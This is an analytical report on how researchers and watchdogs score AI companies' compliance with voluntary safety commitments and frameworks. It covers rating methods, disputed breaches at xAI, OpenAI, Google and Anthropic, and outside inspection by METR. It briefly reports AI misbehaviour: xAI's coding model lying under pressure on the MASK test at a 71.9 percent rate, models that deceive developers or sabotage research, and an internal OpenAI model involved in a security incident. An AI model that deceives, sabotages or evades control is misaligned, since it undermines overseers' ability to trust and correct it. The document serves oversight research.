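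Companies sometimes got credit for conduct that outsiders can hardly observe. For one indicator, Wang and colleagues required companies to share non-public safety information with each other, but accepted membership of certain industry groups as evidence, mainly the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. On this basis, 56 percent of the companies got the point. Membership is easy to verify, but it does not show what a company told the other members.

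### Commitments that did not apply

The companies scored highest, averaging 92.2 percent, on the commitment to develop watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks. But eight of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default, for a total of 32 of the 59 points awarded. These default points raised the average, but the eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment.

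They made a larger difference to individual companies. Palantir earned 14 of its 30 possible points, or 47 percent, but seven of the 14 were for commitments that did not apply to it. On the 23 indicators that did apply, it scored 30 percent.

### Vague promises and the scorers' thresholds

Wang and colleagues were more lenient when a promise was vague and they had evidence on both sides. Their clearest example of vagueness was the seventh commitment, which includes a promise to protect children. They gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also worked against the promise. Meta got the point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which both combat child sexual abuse, even though the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

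Eleven of the 16 companies got credit for protecting children. A partnership with the right organisation could be enough to earn credit for a vague promise like this. The researchers marked companies down for missing evidence but not for contrary evidence.

However, the same sentence of the seventh commitment also produced one of the study's lowest scores. It commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. This pledge is about as vague as the one to protect children, but only two companies earned the point for it. Wang and colleagues required a company to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority. Google qualified because its team assesses products before launch, and Inflection because its team can block malicious users.

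| Indicator from the seventh commitment | Companies that got credit, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **Advance AI safety research** | 12 |
| **Protect children** | 11 |
| **Advance privacy** | 10 |
| **Empower trust and safety teams** | 2 |

Companies earned 55 percent of the points for these four vague indicators and 53 percent for the other 26. If vagueness raised scores by itself, we would expect a larger difference. The range within the table, from 2 companies to 12, probably depends a lot on how much the scorers demanded for each promise, though the companies may also have done more to research safety than to empower teams.

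The eighth commitment supports this explanation. It includes a loosely worded promise to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. The scorers required a sustained initiative that covered all four subjects, and no company got the point. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund that supported AI education, but OpenAI got a zero because the fund's description mentioned only one of the four subjects, AI's capabilities.

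The threshold could vary even within one indicator. Companies were supposed to report their models' significant limitations. Google got the point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supported. OpenAI had published a document describing several safety challenges, but got a zero because the document did not cover its model's limitations comprehensively.

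The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 scores, which the whole team settled by discussion. The team also refined its criteria during scoring, as disagreements arose. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it meant setting some thresholds after seeing the evidence. The team published a reason for each score, so readers can check how a threshold affected the result.

### Accepting companies' own reports

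In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight commitments to limit deceptive AI-generated content about elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by a US law and policy institute, rated how well the signatories followed through. The reviewers used what the companies reported on three occasions: in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in updates for the accord's website that September, and in reply to the Center's own request in December. They rated each commitment as met, partially met or not met on each occasion, then kept the company's best rating for that commitment.

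In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers assumed good faith and accepted companies' written claims as true, according to the methods appendix. This raises the rating of any company that claims to have done more than it did. It also makes precise wording less useful, because if a company falsely said that it had met a deadline, the reviewers would record the promise as kept, even though a quick search might show otherwise.

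The reviewers did give lower ratings to vague claims. In its update for the accord's website, Google said only that it supported media literacy efforts, and they rated its commitment to public education as partially met. In its reply to Warner, Google described specific work, including a €25 million investment in media literacy programs, and they rated the same commitment as met. The ratings differed because Google gave more detail in its reply, though it may have been doing the same work throughout.

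The reviewers used a single rating for "commitment not met" and "no information provided". Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5 percent of these ratings, and companies whose reports did not address the commitment received the other 34.5 percent. So none of these ratings required the reviewers to find that a company had broken its promise.

The Brennan Center rated Microsoft's commitment to assess the election risks of its models as not met, because Microsoft mentioned no risk evaluations in any of its three reports. That rating may be misleading, since Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft credit for internal red-teaming, which means attacking its own models to find weaknesses. Microsoft's silence in the reports is therefore weak evidence that it broke the election promise, though it may have done so, because red-teaming need not cover elections.

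OpenAI also did not mention such testing in its first two reports and got "not met" both times. In December it described its red-teaming to the Brennan Center and got "met". It had set up a network of outside testers in 2023, before it signed the accord, so its rating may have improved largely because it reported more. Because each company kept its best rating, OpenAI's earlier silence did not affect its overall result. This rule makes missing a report matter less, but a company that never replied, such as NetApp, still got "not met" on all eight commitments.

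The reviewers marked a commitment "not applicable" when it could not reasonably apply to a company. For example, they did not expect Arm, which designs computer processors, to have policies on deceptive content. This avoids giving companies unearned points, which the White House study did with watermarking. But the reviewers also accepted a company's own statement that a commitment did not apply, which could let a company avoid commitments it found inconvenient.

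One of the Center's rules favours loose wording. Some of the accord's commitments introduce examples with non-binding phrases such as "this might include", and the reviewers scrutinised these less than binding phrases such as "by sharing best practices". This is reasonable, because a company can keep a promise that "might include" a measure without taking that measure. But it means that the same evidence can earn a higher rating under a looser promise.

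The effect on the results seems to have been small. Among the first 24 signatories on the Center's list, companies fully met the four commitments worded with "might include", "may include" or "for instance" in 36 of 86 applicable cases (42 percent), and the other four in 33 of 88 (38 percent). The difference could easily come from subject matter, since the looser group includes detecting deceptive content and the other includes assessing models for risk. Scoring silence strictly may also have offset scoring loose wording leniently. Half of the 24 companies got "not met" for educating the public, although the accord introduces its examples for that commitment with "for instance".

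### Unanswered surveys

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence about nine AI companies on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The experts judged companies mostly against standards of good practice, so their grades measure adequacy more than compliance. But they too had to decide how to grade a company when it disclosed nothing.

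The Institute avoided part of this problem by choosing indicators for which it expected to find meaningful evidence. It left out companies' spending on security for model weights because they rarely disclose it. As a result, the index doesn't penalize a company with excellent but secret security, which would get a zero in the White House study, but it doesn't penalize a company with terrible security either.

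To fill other gaps, the Institute sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Responding is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that does not answer can lose credit in that area. It may also get lower grades in other areas because the experts have less evidence about it.

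The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the index, although Z.ai, in fifth, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 of a grade point. It is hard to tell how much answering helped, because companies with better safety practices are probably also more willing to describe them. For example, xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. But the experts also criticised its safety testing and its products' role in producing sexual images of minors.

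The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and let the experts decide how to interpret gaps in the evidence. The experts disagreed about this when they graded governance, including protections for whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F in this area. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much each expert lowered a company's grade for missing evidence.

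The Institute also tried to keep the experts from judging companies' silence unfairly. It gave them a summary of Chinese regulation and explained that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

Unlike Wang and colleagues and the Brennan Center, the Institute used investigative journalism, which can reveal conduct that companies would rather hide. The experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. But journalists investigate some companies more than others, so a company that attracts less attention could treat its critics just as badly without the experts learning of it.

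### One promise under two coding rules

Wang and colleagues published the reasons for their scores, so the promise to empower trust and safety teams can be rescored. They required a named trust and safety team with evidence of resources or authority. A more lenient rule would credit any constructive step, as they did for protecting children. Such steps could include any team, council, committee or funded staff for safe or responsible AI that the company had disclosed.

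| | Published rule | Constructive-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies that get credit** | Google, Inflection | Google, Inflection, Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Scale AI |
| **Compliance rate** | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Under the second rule, Adobe gains a point for its AI ethics engineering team, Cohere for a council that informs its business decisions, and Salesforce for funding staff to work on responsible AI. Amazon and Anthropic still get no point, because Amazon disclosed only employee training and Anthropic disclosed only a company-wide aim to speed up safety work. A coder who also accepted the training and the aim as constructive steps would report 75 percent.

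The strict rule may miss companies that empowered their teams without publicising it, or that used a different name for them. The lenient rule can credit a company that sets up a committee and then ignores it. Under that rule, OpenAI would gain a point for its Safety and Security Committee, although in 2024 it also disbanded the Superalignment team. None of the 14 zeros under the published rule is based on evidence that a company weakened its trust and safety team, so a coder who assumed compliance unless a breach was proven would report that all 16 companies kept the promise.

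## Which clauses of AI safety frameworks produce recorded breaches

Outsiders have rarely checked systematically whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. Most of the evidence is individual accusations, many from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. An accusation is easiest to settle when it concerns a number the company has published. If the company worded the commitment vaguely or did the relevant work in private, the dispute usually goes unresolved.

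### Numbers, deadlines and tiers

The clearest case comes from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, whose Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

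Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model, which writes software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent in tests. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, noticed the discrepancy, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it as a violation.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a survey of such cases for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes xAI as arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. But xAI's model card doesn't mention the limit. In it, xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", though it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company never directly admitted a violation.

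Gallagher argues that a model that carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do, may pose a greater risk of escaping human control than a chatbot. Someone coding compliance could record a breach without settling that argument, because 71.9 is above the limit of 50 and the sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models.

The release could not have broken California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) because the law had not yet taken effect. xAI (2025) has since replaced the document with a Frontier AI Framework, which it describes as compliant with SB 53, and xAI (2026) issued another version in June. The original limit was precise but lenient, since a model could lie on 49 percent of the questions and pass. Gallagher gives 49 percent as the rate for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking.

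In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished an evaluation days later than its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required. Outsiders could not have known, because the testing happened inside the company, but the precise schedule made the delay obvious to Anthropic's staff. If the policy had called for "regular" evaluations, they would probably have had nothing to report. A study that recorded this breach would be measuring both whether Anthropic meets its deadlines and whether it discloses missing them.

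OpenAI's case looks just as checkable at first. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework sets out three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also covers harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it.

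*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and its reports on them gave no tiers. The company replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its reports and frameworks.

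Anyone can search the three reports for a tier, so the omission is easy to establish. Whether it is a breach depends on what OpenAI promised, which was less than the accusation implies. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so the provision is discretionary. It called its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for those on AI self-improvement. It also said it would publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but did not expressly promise a tier for each one.

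The reports contain some of the same information in another form. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the new models "High" for cybersecurity under the company's older *Preparedness Framework*. The Preparedness Framework defines High in almost the same way as the newer document defines Tier 2, so a reader can work out the cybersecurity tier. The loss-of-control tier is harder to work out because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, although it has one for AI self-improvement.

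A coder could reasonably argue that the "details" of an assessment should include its result, and so record three breaches, while another coder could read the same words and record none. The dispute appears to be unresolved.

### Disputed meanings

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about a clause in its Preparedness Framework that the company itself called unclear. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, that rating can trigger safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

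Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI had already given its defence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal use of a High model required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

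Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Much of the critics' evidence came from OpenAI's own report. The company acknowledged that it monitored internal use with a delay, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The main question was therefore whether the framework required more than that.

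Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts, who concluded that the model had not shown this ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, although it lacked definitive evidence. On autonomy, however, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own interpretation would probably have required the safeguards.

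OpenAI said it would state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. The California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. Without a ruling, a coder would have to choose between most critics' reading of the clause and OpenAI's later explanation of it. A coder who always accepted the developer's explanation would rarely record a breach of an ambiguous clause.

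A similar problem arose with Google's Frontier Safety Framework in the same month. According to Gallagher, Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

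"Material" is vague, but a score more than twice as high seems material on almost any reading. Google might still have argued that a reasoning test shows little about the dangers its framework covers. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson instead said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said it had also done extra safety tests and that the results supported the release.

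A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. That would undermine Google's first answer, but not the second. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, required Google to run evaluations but did not mention publishing them. If Google ran the additional tests, it may have kept its promise whatever "material" means. So although the dispute began with a vague phrase, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about what Google did out of public view. This account comes from the organisation that accused Google.

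### A model used only inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Critics then asked whether the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders could hardly have asked earlier, because OpenAI was using the model only internally.

The rating matters because OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The consequence is fairly precise, but the threshold that triggers it is much less precise.

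According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach that threshold in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target.

Calvin said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported that view. But he noted that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the incident might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw. That doubt applies only to the first way of meeting the criteria. A critic who relied on the second would have to show that the strategy was novel and the target hardened.

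OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August it said that it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, and that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was not involved in the incident. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, called Astra the first model OpenAI was designating Critical. The internal model therefore had no public Critical designation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated that model.

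OpenAI slowed its work after the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons, not a Critical rating for the internal model. A coder who asked only whether OpenAI had paused training might mark the promise as kept without knowing whether it applied or whether the pause covered the right model.

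The case also reopened the February dispute. Johnston argued that the model in the incident clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of it as the reason for not applying the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and says it will revise the Preparedness Framework. Outside reviewers with access to the internal model's test records might be able to determine whether it met the old threshold.

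### What a count of breaches would show

Only two of these six cases would count as breaches if a researcher required a company's admission or a clear conflict between its framework's text and its published results, but all six would count if a credible allegation were enough.

| Case | Main obstacle to a verdict | Breach needs proof | Allegation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI's dishonesty limit** | None of substance | Breach | Breach |
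| **Anthropic's late evaluation** | Hidden until Anthropic reported it | Breach | Breach |
| **OpenAI's risk tiers** | Unclear duty to publish a tier | No breach | Breach |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards** | Disputed wording and no robust test of autonomy | No breach | Breach |
| **Google's Deep Think** | Little public evidence about the tests | No breach | Breach |
| **OpenAI's internal model** | Hidden conduct and a disputed threshold | No breach | Breach |

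Under the stricter rule, the first three clauses, which look checkable, produce two breaches, and the last three produce none. Under the looser rule, each group produces three. Neither count includes the promises that companies kept, so the counts can't show whether companies are more careful with loosely worded promises or equally careful with both kinds.

Breach rates depend on how many clauses of each kind the frameworks contain. If the companies' frameworks contained 50 checkable clauses and 500 loose ones, three breaches in each group would give rates of 6 percent and 0.6 percent. With 500 checkable clauses and 50 loose ones, the rates would be reversed. Stelling and colleagues found many aspects of risk management missing or under-specified in the frameworks they assessed, so loose clauses may well be more common, but that finding doesn't provide the counts needed to calculate a rate.

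The cases are also a biased selection, because each one is public only because a company admitted a lapse or someone made an accusation. Much of the accusers' evidence came from the companies' own documents. xAI published the score that exceeded its limit, and OpenAI published the note that described its wording as ambiguous. A company that released models without reporting any tests would have given critics much less evidence.

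Three of the six cases involve OpenAI. The count doesn't show whether OpenAI breaks its commitments more often than its competitors or simply releases more models, publishes more about them and attracts more attention. The proven breaches also don't show where the greatest danger lies. One was a delay of a few days, while the possible breach with the most serious consequences, over the Critical threshold, remains undecided.

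Even the grouping of clauses as precise or vague depends on hindsight. OpenAI's promise about tiers looks precise on its own but less so alongside its qualifications, and the Critical pledge combines a definite duty with a disputable trigger. A researcher who classified clauses after learning how each dispute turned out could easily label clauses vague because their disputes were unresolved, and then conclude that vague clauses lead to unresolved disputes. To avoid this, researchers would need to classify the wording of every provision in every framework before looking for breaches. They could then check each provision against every relevant model release, including releases that nobody complained about.

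### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the content, which gives them a reason to care how easily their compliance can be checked. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Johnston called this a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, if it follows the current version and is honest about it.

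A company that promises more than the law requires therefore takes a legal risk that a less ambitious company avoids. As with Heyes's polluting firms, its expected penalty depends on how likely a breach is and how likely someone is to prove it. A demanding promise makes a breach more likely, and precise wording makes proof more likely, so a company can lower both probabilities by promising less in vaguer terms.

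The fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in under half an hour. If the fine is too small to make companies keep their promises, as Gallagher argues, it also seems too small to explain much careful drafting. Companies may still want to avoid an official finding that they broke a safety law, because the damage to their reputation and to public trust could harm them far more than the fine.

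Critics see this incentive in Anthropic's response to SB 53. The company had supported the bill, and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contained "if-then" commitments that tied specific safeguards to specific model capabilities. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Those commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher concludes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document "to be easy to pass".

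If that description is right, a high compliance rate for the document would be accurate and would mislead only people who assumed it also covered the more demanding policy.

OpenAI also separated its legal document from its main safety policy. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53. In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law, and by July Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The Preparedness Framework contains the pledge to halt development of a Critical model, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no equally explicit promise.

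OpenAI says it keeps two documents because it wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to follow its evolving practices, so that framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. When OpenAI announced its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The legal document adds two risk categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it is not simply a weaker copy of the older one.

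These examples fit the idea that legal duties push companies towards legally safer wording, but they don't prove it. xAI's December 2025 framework is a partial counterexample, because the company said it contained quantitative thresholds and complied with SB 53. The incentive could still matter beyond California. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

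Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the promise first. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies when keeping them became inconvenient. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it in secret, but a study of compliance with the current text would record no breach and would miss the lost commitment. If companies tend to remove the precise clauses that are hardest to keep, the remaining clauses will look increasingly well kept.

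### The case for flexible wording

The reasons Gallagher reports for Anthropic's change concern the voluntary policy, not the separate compliance document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Finding such a capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

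Karnofsky's argument is a serious objection to assuming that stricter wording always makes breaches easier to detect. A clause can state clearly what follows from a test result but leave the company to run and interpret the test. The more severe the consequence, the more reason staff have to interpret a doubtful result favourably. Outsiders would then see a precise promise and no breach. A softer commitment might produce more honest reports, since staff would have less to lose by admitting that a model was dangerous, but those reports might not change what the company does.

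Another argument is that nobody yet knows which precise rules would be good. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. xAI's limit on the dishonesty rate on MASK shows how a precise rule might turn out to be a poor one. The company suggested that its coding model scored badly partly because it was trained to answer any request that showed no clear harmful intent. If so, the model's score might be a poor measure of whether it would escape human control, and refusing to release it might have achieved little.

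Critics can accept that point and still object to how xAI handled the limit. The company could have revised it and explained why before releasing the model. Instead, it released a model that exceeded the limit still in its published framework. When a company changes its commitments openly, before it needs an exception, outsiders still have a text they can check. OpenAI's explanation of its ambiguous clause was less useful to them because it came with the release it was meant to justify.

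The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones linked to risk, and reverse the change to its pause commitments. It also praises the company for promising external audits. Quantitative thresholds would make breaches easier to prove, but the company would still choose them and could choose lenient ones, as xAI did with its 50 percent limit.

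Lawmakers can write some precise clauses themselves. OpenAI's governance framework contains many discretionary phrases, such as "as appropriate" and "may solicit", but its wording is much firmer on the deadlines that SB 53 sets for reviewing the document and publishing changes. A company can't loosen these deadlines without breaking the law. They are easy to check, but they cover procedure rather than how safe a model must be.

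Gallagher offers financial accounting as an example of how to go further. Auditors check American companies against accounting rules written by a nonprofit board of experts under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop methods of achieving them. This would take much of the drafting away from the companies that benefit from loose wording. The new bodies would still have to decide how much testing is enough for models that nobody has built yet, and they too might have to write "appropriate" in places until they knew more.

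## What inspection inside AI companies could and could not settle

An inspector with access to Google's test records could probably have settled the dispute over Deep Think by checking whether the company ran the extra tests it described. Similar access at OpenAI would not have settled the dispute over its risk tiers, because the three reports are already public and people disagree about whether OpenAI had promised to name a tier in them. Access can remove much of the bias that comes from hidden conduct, but it does far less to resolve disputes about what a commitment means.

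Internal records can sometimes help clarify wording too. If OpenAI's staff had written down what their clause on misalignment safeguards meant when they drafted it, an inspector could compare that note with the company's later explanation. But the note would show only what the company intended, whereas outsiders had relied on the published text. And if the drafters never decided what "appropriate" required, an inspector would not find an answer in the files.

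### What a reviewer might see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. It sorts the information a reviewer might use into four kinds, which the table applies to a company that promised 500 hours of testing before a release.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it might show |
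|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who was responsible for the testing |
| **Procedural** | Internal reports, approval emails | Whether a manager signed off the tests |
| **Operational** | Staff interviews, watching people work | Whether staff followed the procedure |
| **Technical** | System logs, test results | How many hours the tests ran |

A reviewer who saw only structural information could easily miss a shortfall of 300 hours. Homewood and colleagues still offer this level of access as a "minimalist" option for companies that care more about security than about confident findings. Such a review would hardly raise the detection rate, so readers learn little from hearing that an outsider reviewed a company unless they know what the outsider saw.

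Full access also has limits. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success, and they may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

If the company had promised "appropriate care" instead, the same records might still leave engineers disagreeing about whether its testing was enough.

### Turning a commitment into something to check

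A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to follow, but the grades for vague commitments are open to interpretation. Homewood and colleagues warn that such reviews may become "mere box-ticking exercises" when a commitment covers a wide range of behaviour. A reviewer could mark "appropriate care" as met whether a company tested for a year or an afternoon.

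Another approach is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. In one of the paper's invented examples, a company wants its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. Its controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then checks a random sample of the controls.

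Checking a list of controls produces clearer verdicts, but only about the controls. For example, a company could have two employees with the title of monitor while its safety case went out of date. The G20 coders had a similar problem when they replaced "strong measures" with an easier test. In AI inspections, the company under review, or a firm it hires, may write the test.

The third approach grades the company's processes on a maturity scale, usually with five levels. If the commitment is to forecast when models will become dangerous, a company at the lowest level does little or no forecasting. At the third level, a common target, it forecasts consistently and has "fully integrated" the results into management decisions. Someone still has to judge what full integration means. Homewood and colleagues think this approach probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, which is a single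 pass mark.

### Rewriting a discretionary clause

Anthropic's 2025 framework, which Homewood and colleagues quote, says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An inspector who searched every file and found no sign of an outside expert would not have found a breach, because "may" also allows the company to consult nobody. The paper recommends replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that specify what would trigger a consultation. One possible version, with an arbitrary figure, is:

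> If a model scores 50 percent or more on any dangerous-capability test listed in this framework, the company must obtain written opinions from two outside experts before it makes its final decision on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

A reviewer could then prove a breach with ordinary records.

| What the reviewer has to show | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| **The duty applied** | Test logs with a score of 54 percent on 3 May |
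| **The company made its final decision** | A decision signed on 10 May |
| **It did not have the opinions** | No earlier opinions on file, and confirmation from both experts that the company first contacted them on 14 May |

The experts' confirmation matters because a missing document might only have been misfiled. Under the original clause, all of these records together would prove nothing.

The new clause does not guarantee a useful consultation, because the company could choose easy tests or friendly experts, or ignore the experts' advice. Its staff would also have a reason to prefer a score of 49 percent, the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. If a model scores 30 percent, the duty to consult never arises, so a study should leave the provision out for that model instead of counting it as kept.

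### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, whose role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment, office space, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

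METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

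These terms are better for readers than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

The first results of the deeper access came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, so readers have to take a good deal on trust but can tell which conclusions this applies to.

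The access revealed details that outsiders could not have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

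Access did not settle whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but judged it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. In the companion assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

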